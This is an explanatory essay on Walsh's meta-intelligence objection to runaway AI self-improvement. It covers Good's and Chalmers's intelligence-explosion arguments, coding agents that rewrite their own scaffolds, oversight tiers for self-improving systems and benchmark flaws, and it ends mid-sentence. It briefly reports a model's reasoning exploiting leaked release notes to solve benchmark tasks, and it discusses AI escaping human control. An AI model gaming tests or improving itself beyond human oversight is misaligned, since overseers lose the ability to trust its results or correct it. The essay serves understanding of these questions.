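# The meta-intelligence argument: can a learning system improve its own capacity to improve?

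## What does it mean to improve the capacity to improve?

The meta-intelligence argument is an objection to the idea that machine intelligence will one day undergo runaway growth and outpace its makers. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, put it forward under that name in 2016. It rests on the difference between doing a task and getting better at it. Walsh argued that a machine might transcribe speech more accurately than any person and still have no way to make itself a better learner. In his view, people who expect runaway growth confuse these two abilities.

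The forecast he was attacking comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good called this the intelligence explosion. He had described the mechanism as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In a line quoted on organism.earth, he also judged it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has proved much more accurate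 than his date.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. Its skill at design therefore follows from the definition, and Good did not show that a machine with a gift for chess or translation would also have a gift for designing machines. A machine could be superb at most intellectual work and mediocre at design. It would then not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and no intelligence explosion would follow from his argument. Walsh's objection concerns this possible gap between skill at other intellectual work and skill at design.

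### Models, training and benchmarks

Walsh's argument concerns machine learning, and a spam filter can illustrate the terms. A programmer could write the filter's rules by hand, such as blocking any message that contains the word "lottery". In machine learning, engineers instead collect training data, say 100,000 messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and run a program called the learning algorithm on them. This produces a model, which in this case is the filter itself. The model is a formula that takes in a message and labels it spam or not spam, using many adjustable numbers called weights.

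Training is the process of setting the weights. In the commonest method, the algorithm runs the model on some examples, measures the error, works out for each weight which direction would reduce the error, and moves the weight a small step that way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Engineers choose it rather than having the algorithm learn it, and the search for good values of such settings is called hyperparameter tuning. Engineers may also choose which properties of a message the algorithm uses, such as the sender's address or the number of exclamation marks, which is called feature engineering. Feature engineering matters less in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, because the early layers learn useful properties from raw data. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are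 deep networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. Developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

Engineers test a filter on messages they kept out of the training data. A benchmark is a fixed test of this kind with an agreed scoring rule, so people can use it to compare models. It measures task performance, which is how well a system does a given job. You can't tell from a score of 98 percent how much work it took to reach that score, or how much another month of work would raise it.

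The distinction that matters for Walsh's argument is between the algorithm and the model. Training produces a new spam filter but doesn't change the learning algorithm. Even if the filter caught every piece of spam, the update rule above would be the same.

### Walsh's objection, step by step

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gave six arguments against a technological singularity. By that he meant the point at which people build a machine that can redesign itself to become more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He considered the meta-intelligence argument one of the strongest.

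The philosopher David Chalmers thought that people who had produced a human-level AI by machine learning would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh questioned why this was probable, since progress in learning algorithms had been neither rapid nor easy. A system may use machine learning to get better at understanding text or proving mathematical identities, but that does not equip it to improve its learning algorithm, which is a separate piece of software that somebody else wrote.

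He then turned to practitioners' experience, writing that learning algorithms frequently "top out" on a task, after which neither feature engineering nor parameter tuning (adjusting settings like the learning rate) seems to improve their performance. He implies that if skilled engineers can't push a method past its ceiling, there is little reason to expect the method to get past it unaided. How strongly a plateau supports this depends on its cause, which may not be the learning algorithm.

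Deep learning was the obvious counterexample in 2016, since it had just transformed speech recognition and computer vision. Walsh answered that the gains had come largely from bigger data sets and deeper networks, with graphics processors supplying the extra computing. Getting better at recognizing speech had not made deep learning better at learning. "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves," he wrote, because people had improved them through hard thought.

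Walsh's last piece of evidence was that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general. Raw IQ scores have risen over the past century, but slowly, and raising one's own is about as painful as it was a hundred years ago. He suggested that electronic brains might struggle in the same way. In 2016 he also wrote that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities, but he cut that sentence from the 2017 version of *The Singularity May Never Be Near* in AI Magazine and left the rest of the argument unchanged.

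The clearest example of the argument is in Walsh's later book, *2062*. In the extract published by Scroll.in, he describes Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. If it had to learn Mandarin again, it would take just as long as the first time. Walsh contrasts it with humans, "who get to be better learners as they learn new tasks". This fits poorly with the earlier paper, which used humans as the example of how hard it is to learn to learn.

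The argument contains a logical claim and a historical one. The logical claim is that skill at a task does not entail the ability to increase that skill. This is correct, and a speech recogniser is enough to prove it. The historical claim is that learning systems up to 2016 had not improved their own learning algorithms, which later systems could overturn. Neither claim shows that no machine ever will. Walsh writes that there is "no reason" to think a system can do it, which puts the burden of argument on those who expect runaway improvement. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, reviews all six of Walsh's arguments and considers a singularity more likely than Walsh does, but he calls this argument probably the strongest.

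### What Walsh did not deny

In both versions of the paper, Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and said that many of his colleagues did too. He doubted only the exponential growth that is supposed to follow. On his account, superhuman machines might arrive and people might still have to "program much of this painfully" themselves.

Walsh pointed out that the term "exponential" requires care. The function 2^t doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date, while 1/(1−t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Only the second function has a mathematical singularity, and many proponents argue only for exponential growth. Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Walsh simply assumed that some reasonable scale exists, but the same difficulty affects any claim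 that a system is improving faster or slower. For example, a filter that goes from 90 to 95 percent accuracy gains five points and one that goes from 98 to 99 percent gains one, but both halve their errors.

Walsh's timeline has shifted. In *2062* he estimated that machines would take at least half a century to match humans, and possibly a century or more. His 2026 book, *God AI*, seems to concede more. Nick Mattiske's review in Insights Magazine, *Centaurs or Idols?*, reports that Walsh now sees a real potential for exponential growth, because language models can train themselves to get better and computers can run all day. That is close to what he thought improbable in 2016. Mattiske also reports that Walsh thinks doomsday scenarios overestimate how much room for improvement there is. Bill Browne, who reviewed the book for The Point (2026), understands Walsh to predict that smarter-than-human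 AI is coming, probably within this lifetime, while giving several reasons why it might prove out of reach. Reviewers' paraphrases are weak evidence that Walsh has changed his mind, and neither reviewer reports that he has withdrawn the meta-intelligence argument.

In September 2026 he wrote on the subject for The Guardian. The Slovenian article *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco*, in Slovenske novice, reports that he called superintelligence probably still quite distant, since a system can succeed at specific tasks without being more intelligent than people in every field. This resembles the older distinction, but it contrasts narrow skill with general skill, whereas the meta-intelligence argument contrasts skill of any breadth with the ability to increase it.

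### Three levels, in one spam filter

"Improvement" can refer to at least three things, and the spam filter keeps them apart. (The figures are invented.)

Suppose engineers train their spam filter on 200,000 messages instead of 100,000, and the share of spam that slips through falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The filter is better, but the learning algorithm has not changed, so the next filter will take as much data and computation to train as this one did.

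Suppose a new learning algorithm cuts the leakage to 2 percent with only 10,000 messages. The filter it produces may be no better than the old one, but every later filter will be easier to train, in every language and for every new kind of fraud. This better training method raises the capacity to improve, which is how much performance goes up for a given amount of further effort, data and computing. If S is the score and E is the effort, a better filter has a higher S, while the capacity to improve is ΔS/ΔE, the gain in score per unit of effort.

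Finally, suppose the new algorithm took a team a year to discover. The team then writes a program that generates and tests candidate algorithms and finds an equally useful one every month. The team now has a better way of finding training methods, so ΔS/ΔE rises faster than before.

These quantities can change independently, and even in opposite directions. A filter that already stops 99.9 percent of spam has almost nothing left to gain, so its ΔS/ΔE is close to zero when its S is highest.

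So far people have done all the improving. In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements, which requires the trained system to help find better training methods. A spam filter cannot do this, however good it gets, because sorting mail doesn't help invent learning algorithms, and the same is true of Deep Speech 2. A model that writes computer code could help, since learning algorithms are themselves code, but how strongly its improvements would feed back into further improvement has to be measured.

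The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion, drew this distinction before Walsh did. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits his writings of 2001 and 2007 with defining recursive self-improvement as an expansion of a system's capacity to improve, rather than just a gain in task performance. Proponents and skeptics of the explosion disagree about whether machines will expand their own capacity in this way. Researchers now draw a similar distinction among working systems. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service software, borrows a taxonomy in which "bounded" self-improvement is held to fixed external criteria, while "open-ended" self-improvement can also change the mechanisms that govern improvement. For example, a filter that retrains itself every night on the messages users flag is bounded.

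Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, did not count adding hardware as recursive improvement. Almost any system does better with more memory, a faster processor or a wider network connection, but these additions don't make it better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory, not just buy more of the type it already has. Most of the deep-learning gains that Walsh described also fail this test, because they came from bigger data sets and bigger networks.

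The distinction is less clear in practice. If ten times as many computers cut each experiment from ten hours to one, researchers can test ten times as many learning algorithms in a week, so an ordinary purchase speeds up the search for better methods. But another speedup of this kind requires another purchase.

### Which system is the "self"?

It is not obvious which parts of a modern AI system count as "itself". The narrowest candidate is the model, meaning its weights. A language model improves itself in this sense if, for example, the learning algorithm trains it further on text it wrote, which changes the weights but not the algorithm.

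A wider definition of the learning system includes the scaffold, which is the code that passes instructions to a language model, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which can use tools and act over many steps. Because the scaffold is code, an agent that can edit files can edit its own scaffold. This may raise its score on a benchmark of software bugs without changing the model's weights.

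A still wider definition of the system includes the whole laboratory, with its staff, computers, data and agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defends this reading of Good, arguing that recursive improvement can run through people, agents, automated evaluators and machines together, and need not involve one AI rewriting itself. The improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity to improve in the next. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

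A laboratory also contains many different jobs. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, lists the ones that would have to be automated before an AI could build its successor alone. Data scientists work on theory and coders put it into practice. Systems engineers take toy models to production scale, other staff look for new training data, and safety teams check the result. Coding is already well on the way to being automated, but it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

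A claim of self-improvement means little unless it specifies what the self includes, because that boundary determines what the evidence can show. The same article reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026. That is a fact about the laboratory, and it doesn't establish whether Claude improved any learning algorithm, including its own. Under the widest boundary, some recursion has existed for decades, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

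*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of published studies, distinguishes a loop that changes the system running it (its weights, scaffold, memory or the component that proposes improvements) from one that only improves a separate target. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold passes this test, but one that builds a better spam filter does not. Passing is not enough to meet Walsh's requirement, because the agent may have become better at fixing bugs without becoming better at rewriting scaffolds.

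Any self-improving system needs a verifier to judge which changes to keep. The verifier can be a test, a proof checker, a person or another model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment, and argues that the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can improve. Salvaggio (2026) makes a related point in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* when he asks what the "self" is. He argues that models have advanced fastest where a program can mark answers right or wrong, as in coding and mathematics, and that this doesn't show they are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

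Self-improving systems differ in how much they involve people. *CARE* sorts them into three groups. In the first, a person reviews each update. In the second, the system improves automatically, but people oversee it and control deployment. In the third, a closed loop runs without human intervention. The CARE system belongs to the second group. It traces its own errors and trains its models automatically, but a new version has to pass evaluation and deployment gates before it reaches customers.

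## Does being good at a task imply being good at improving?

Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it can support two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that a system can be good at a task and still be unable to improve itself. The stronger claim is that the capable systems people build will probably lack this ability. Walsh needs the stronger claim, since he was arguing that runaway growth is improbable, but his charge that others confuse the two abilities supports only the weaker one.

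The entailment claim is that a system's skill at its tasks does not guarantee that it can improve itself. The probability claim is that a skilled system is unlikely to be able to improve itself. The first claim can be true while the second is false. Being able to sprint does not entail being able to jump, but a coach looking for long jumpers would do well to start with sprinters. Likewise, the entailment claim would still be true even if a skilled system had a 99% chance of being able to improve itself. Supporting the probability claim takes evidence about which abilities occur together in real systems.

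Walsh had some evidence of this kind, because the deep-learning systems of 2016 had become much better at speech and vision without improving deep learning itself. But each of those systems did one narrow job, while the forecasts he argued against are about machines that outperform people at almost everything. Even many narrow systems that can't improve themselves would be weak evidence about whether a general one could.

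### Chalmers's argument

Walsh's example of the confusion was a sentence by David Chalmers, so it matters what Chalmers was arguing. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

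1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

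Chalmers supported the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Nor is emulating a brain in software, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers did expect direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, and if one of them produces AI, then AI+ follows almost by definition. An opponent could object that humans are already at or near a peak of intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly the human level, but Chalmers found neither objection very plausible.

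A separate argument, a more careful version of Good's, supports the third premise. Chalmers imagined a series of systems, each creating the next, and claimed that each could create a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. His claim depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

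Chalmers considered the thesis the most crucial assumption in his argument and listed ways it might fail. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, or returns might diminish, as in the example just given. Or intelligence might not correlate well with design ability, since "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers". This last objection is essentially what Walsh named the meta-intelligence argument six years later.

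### Who improves the learning algorithm?

The sentence Walsh quoted is from the case for the second premise. Chalmers forecast there that "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm", where "we" means the people who built the AI. Since they, not the AI, do the improving at this step, Chalmers was not inferring the AI's capacity to improve from its skill at other tasks, and the charge of confusion does not apply to the sentence.

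Walsh first asks why it should be likely that "we" can improve the algorithm, which is a fair question for Chalmers. A few sentences later he argues instead that there is no reason to think "the system" can improve it, but Chalmers had not claimed that it could at that point. Walsh's remark that progress in learning algorithms has been neither rapid nor easy bears on the second premise, but it is a mild objection to a forecast that allows decades. His account of deep learning, in which people extend a method through hard thought, supports Chalmers because the second premise requires that kind of progress.

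In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers had already corrected a similar misreading by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that extendibility plays no role in the step from AI+ to AI++. He expected more intelligent systems to keep coming up with new methods. He also wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

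Walsh's objection therefore applies much better to the third premise. Chalmers states the link between intelligence and design capacity as an assumption, so he is not confused there either, but his defence of it is thin. His main example is that even among humans, small differences in design capacity seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. Alan Turing's capacity led to the computer, while an average person's leads to nothing of importance. This reasonably answers the worry about diminishing returns, but it starts from a difference in design capacity, so it can't show that a more intelligent system will have more of that capacity.

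A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley parodied Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers granted that it is far from clear that we can train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who are themselves 10 percent better at teaching. Because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, anyone who rejects the parody but accepts Good's argument must point to facts about the two activities that make designing AI different from teaching.

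Chalmers also offered a version of his argument that mostly avoids the problem. It replaces intelligence with a "self-amplifying" capacity, G, which is any ability where having more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. The argument then needs two assumptions:

- G′(x) is greater than G(x) for us, so we can build something with more G than we have.
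- Whenever one system in the resulting series has, say, 1.1 times as much G as another, it also has at least 1.1 times as much G′.

From these premises it follows by induction that G grows without limit, unless something prevents it. Chalmers's candidate for G was programming ability. Programming is already a kind of design, so this version of the argument doesn't assume that skill at translation or chess brings skill at design. He pointed out that the process could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, provided it was good enough at improving itself. The drawback is that an explosion in programming ability might be of little interest unless other abilities, such as doing science, rise along with it. He thought many of them would, though he called the extent of the correlation a substantive open question.

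### Better at everything, so better at AI research

Yampolskiy answered Walsh with a shorter argument. A superintelligent system is by definition superior to humans in all domains, so it would also be superior at AI research and could potentially make its successors more intelligent, up to any physical or theoretical limit.

The inference to superiority at AI research is valid. People have improved learning algorithms, so a system that is better than people at this work could improve them too. But a system slightly better than the best human researchers might advance the field only slightly faster than they do, and the definition gives no reason to expect each generation to gain as much as the one before.

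Yampolskiy conceded more than he had to when he called Walsh's objection probably the strongest of the six. His reason was that a superintelligent system will improve intelligence if that is possible, but this possibility "remains a speculation". That differs slightly from Walsh's reason, which was doubt that a skilled system would be able to improve itself. Yampolskiy was unsure whether any further improvement was possible.

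In Yampolskiy's reply, being good at tasks implies being good at improving because the system is good at everything. *Against the singularity hypothesis* also treats the disputed quantity as the general intelligence of artificial agents, and a lot depends on what "general" means. If it means every intellectual task, AI research is included by definition. If it means a high average across many tasks, a system could qualify and still be a poor AI researcher. This would be a little surprising in a human, because many intelligence researchers think a common factor underlies many different cognitive abilities. But Chalmers warned that correlations found in humans need not hold in artificial systems. The dispute is then about whether a particular system can do AI research, rather than what intelligence implies in general.

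### A speech recogniser, a chess engine and a coding agent

Walsh is right about speech recognisers, whose task has almost no overlap with the work of improving them. A recogniser turns sound into text. To improve it, someone has to choose recordings, change the network, rewrite the training program and run experiments, and accurate transcription does none of this. At most the recogniser could label more recordings for its successor to train on, which would give the same algorithm more data.

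A chess engine can learn by self-play, which means playing against itself and training on the results. As it improves, so does its opponent, and it can learn more from the next round of games. Skill at the task thus contributes directly to further gains in skill, which never happens in an ordinary speech recogniser. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, cite self-play systems that became superhuman at Go and chess in this way, but note that their learning algorithms stayed fixed and human-designed. The engine's only output is chess moves, which can't express a better training rule. The feedback also ends when there is nothing left to learn about the game, as in checkers, which Yampolskiy gives as an example of a completely solved problem.

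A coding agent differs from both because its scaffold is itself code, so improving the scaffold involves the same bug fixes and feature additions that the agent makes in other people's software. *Hyperagents* describes how the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-modifying coding agent, relies on this overlap. Its benchmark and its self-modification are both coding tasks, so getting better at the benchmark can make it better at modifying itself. As a counterexample, the paper gives an agent that writes poetry, where writing better poems would not necessarily help it edit its own code.

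Some engineers design systems on the assumption that an agent good at its tasks is also good at improving agents. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a program that keeps an archive of past agents and has the best one look through the archive, find an improvement and make it. The program ranks agents by a weighted sum in which the benchmark score counts for half, and cost and running time for a quarter each. This selection rule makes sense only if a small-scale version of the proportionality thesis holds, so that the agent that performs best on the benchmarks is also good at editing agents.

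Researchers can test whether the two skills coincide by measuring the ability to improve a system separately from the ability to do the system's task. Zhang and colleagues do this with a score called improvement@k. They hold fixed an agent that modifies other agents and let it produce up to k new versions of a starting agent. The score is how much better the best new version does on a test than the starting agent did. Agents that had grown better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots under the older method scored about zero when they had to produce better agents for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, a new task. They had become better at their own tasks without gaining a general skill at improving agents.

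Even within coding, building a good agent takes more than writing correct code. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) had agents develop other agents. In weak runs, the agents often settled early on a minimal design and stopped developing it. Successful runs lasted longer, with more time between calls to the scoring program. The agents also rarely kept track of how much time they had left, and often ran out. These correlations across runs don't prove that patience caused the success, but they suggest that building agents requires exploring alternatives and budgeting time. An agent needs little of either to fix a single bug.

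The coding agent is also limited as evidence because it edits its scaffold and leaves the learning algorithm, which Walsh was talking about, unchanged. An agent could edit training programs too, since they are also code. But testing a new training method requires a training run, while testing a bug fix may take seconds, and choosing which methods to test takes research judgment. Coding skill covers part of AI research, and the current disagreement is about the rest.

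### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on training language models, restated the objection for these newer systems in *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay on his site Interconnects. He accepts much more than Walsh did in 2016. He thinks AI is already automating engineering and performing a kind of self-improvement, and that it will automate basic model research such as choosing settings and running minor experiments. But he doubts this will turn into an explosion, which he says would require models to keep producing better models, each model to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction breaks all three conditions and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

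Lambert makes his version of the meta-intelligence argument in the first of his frictions, which is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. He calls it "a big leap" from models getting better at some things to models being better at building themselves and designing experiments. Agents can already run experiments to lower a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together while watching many measures at once. Lambert compares this with AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for network designs and settings. It drew immense hype during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job.

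The other frictions would apply even to a system that was good at research. One is that agents working in parallel bring diminishing returns, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar things and the same few people have to supervise them. Lambert appeals to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among N workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

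1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If, for illustration, p (the share of the job that can be divided among workers) is 90 percent, 10 workers make the job about five times faster, and 10,000 workers make it slightly less than ten times faster. The last friction he describes is that computing power is expensive and people in organisations will keep arguing over who gets it.

Lambert's evidence is mostly his experience of how laboratories train models, so it is more informative about current practice than about future systems. One reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction in the Amdahl comparison is permanent or only a current bottleneck, which is the right question to ask about p. Another asked whether much research might eventually become tasks that are easy to verify, which AI already does well. In the same discussion, Lambert said that models get the most out of existing data but are "quite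 awful" at creating it, and that finding useful ideas for data is very hard.

The best answer to Lambert is a long comment under *State of play of AI progress*, an earlier version of his case that he wrote in 2025 to argue against the forecast *AI 2027*. He argued that research could speed up as much as the forecast says only if computing efficiency and the difficulty of implementing ideas were the sole bottlenecks, and that real research is messier. For example, while building a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small data set for teaching it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find rather than something anyone could have reached through incremental improvements.

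The commenter, who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely, replied that this misses the forecast's claim. *AI 2027* treats superb coders and superb researchers as separate milestones, and supposes that people working without AI help would need about five years to get from the first to the second. Its large speedups depend on AIs that beat humans at all of AI research, including the messy work with data and the search for new approaches. It puts the speedup at about 5 times for superhuman coders and 25 times for superhuman researchers. The commenter thought the figure for coders was too high and preferred about 3.

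This is a good reply to the meta-intelligence argument in general, because it doesn't assume that skill at one task brings skill at another. If models that are good at coding aren't also good at research, developers can try to train them for research directly. The commenter suggested rewarding a model when its research idea improves performance in a small experiment, or training it to predict the results of training runs. Models might also generalise to research from other abilities, as they have often done before. The commenter proposed that unaided people would need 3 to 10 years, rather than 30, to get from AI coders to AI researchers, partly because the field went from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to GPT-4 in about ten years. That comparison is loose because, as the commenter acknowledged, much of the progress came from more computing power.

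The comment also answers the point about resources. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 40 each year, depending on the task. If automated researchers could make this cost fall much faster, a company would recover what it spent on them through lower running costs alone, so it would have a strong reason to give them the computers.

The reply answers the objection about narrowness less completely. A reward for doing well in small experiments is still a single number, and Lambert complains that such numbers leave out most of what makes a good researcher. A system that tried thousands of data sets might find effects like the one in Tülu 3 without any judgment, but someone would have to pay for the training runs. Reasoning about the word "intelligence" can't settle whether judgment learned in small experiments would still work in a full-sized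 model, and the commenter agreed that training AIs to be good scientists is "a big unknown".

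## Why do learning systems level off, and what does that show?

The plateaus Walsh pointed to, where further effort no longer raises a score, are common, but they have several causes. Some of these would stop any learner, however good it was at improving itself.

Suppose the spam filter gets stuck at 94 percent accuracy. Part of the remaining 6 percent may be irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor would make because the inputs don't fully determine the answer. The message "Your parcel is waiting" might be genuine for seven recipients and fraudulent for three, and a filter that sees only the text has to treat all ten alike. Its best choice is to let the message through, which is wrong three times in ten. Wrong labels have much the same effect, because the filter can seldom tell from a message's content that somebody clicked the wrong button.

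The filter may also be too simple. One that only counts words can't tell "the bank called you" from "you called the bank", whatever its weights are. Statisticians call this approximation error. Too little training data causes estimation error: if the word "Tuesday" happened to appear mostly in spam among the training messages, the filter will learn a coincidence. And training itself may fall short. With a badly chosen learning rate or too few steps, the algorithm stops at weights that are worse than the best ones available, which is optimisation error. The total is a sum:

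error = irreducible + approximation + estimation + optimisation

A bigger model reduces approximation error, more data reduces estimation error, and a better training procedure reduces optimisation error. The irreducible error shrinks only if someone changes the task, for example by also showing the filter the sender's address or by correcting the labels. Engineers can partly tell these causes apart by experiment. A filter that gets nearly all its training messages right but many new ones wrong probably needs more data. One that does badly on its training messages too probably needs a different model or better training. If bigger models, more data and longer training all fail to improve the score, the problem may be the test itself.

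### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose 5 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong. A perfect classifier would score 95 percent, because its correct answers wouldn't match the wrong labels. A classifier that improves from 90 to 94 percent on this test has gained only four points, but it has closed four fifths of the gap to the perfect classifier's score.

Its real mistakes fall by the same proportion. If the labels are simply "spam" and "not spam", and the wrong ones are scattered at random, a filter with true accuracy a gets a score of

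0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)

The second term counts the filter's mistakes that are scored as correct because the label is also wrong. When the score rises from 90 to 94 percent, true accuracy rises from about 94.4 to 98.9 percent, so the filter's real error rate falls from about 5.6 to 1.1 percent. Anyone plotting only the scores would see the curve flatten out below 95 percent and might conclude that the method was running into problems.

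Some widely used test sets do contain errors on this scale. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten test sets of images, text and sound. A program used a trained model's predictions to flag doubtful labels, and five crowd workers then judged each flagged item, or a sample where there were too many. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12 percent for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. It was 5.83 percent for ImageNet, the photograph collection that made deep learning famous.

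ImageNet's 2,916 faulty labels don't put the ceiling at exactly 94.17 percent. Only about half of them had a clear correct alternative, and 597 were on photographs that showed both the labelled object and another one, so a good model could still give the expected answer. Labelling mistakes also follow patterns that a model can learn. Northcutt and colleagues found that on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse than smaller ones once people had corrected the labels. A score that keeps rising near the ceiling may therefore partly reflect models learning to predict the annotators' mistakes.

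Audits in 2026 found even higher error rates in much harder tests. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research institute. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in the version released on 12 June, together 42 percent of the original set. Scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's posts. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems, known as Tier 4. If the answer on file was wrong for all 19, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62 percent on the original Tier 4.

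SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes a problem if its fix satisfies tests that it cannot see. Progress on the benchmark looked like a typical plateau, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Software engineers found material faults in 59.4 percent of them. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. Another problem's description covered one bug, but the tests checked for three.

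The 82 faulty problems in the audit make up 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the ceiling would be about 83.6 percent, within three points of the best model's score. But that ceiling was not firm, because models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the release notes of the software it was fixing. Bad tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, so the flattening curve is poor evidence about programming ability.

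Tests can also be too lenient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected many fixes that had passed the tests (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

Scores also depend on the setup used to run a test. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the computing environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. It then reran key models without retraining them, and their scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

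### The floor under language models

For language models, researchers can estimate the irreducible part from the shape of the curve. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be zero if the model always gave that token a probability of 1. No model can do this, because a phrase like "She ordered a cup of" may continue with "tea" or "coffee".

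Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the approximation error, which shrinks as the model grows. The term with D covers estimation and optimisation error, because each model makes a single pass through its data, so more tokens also mean more training steps. E is the loss that would remain with infinitely many weights and infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text", meaning how unpredictable the next token is even to an ideal predictor that has all the preceding text.

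They put E at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading off the positions and colours of its dots, and the published constants turned out to fit them badly. Rounding was partly to blame. The original team had also averaged the errors of the fit instead of summing them, which made its fitting program stop too early. The corrected formula is

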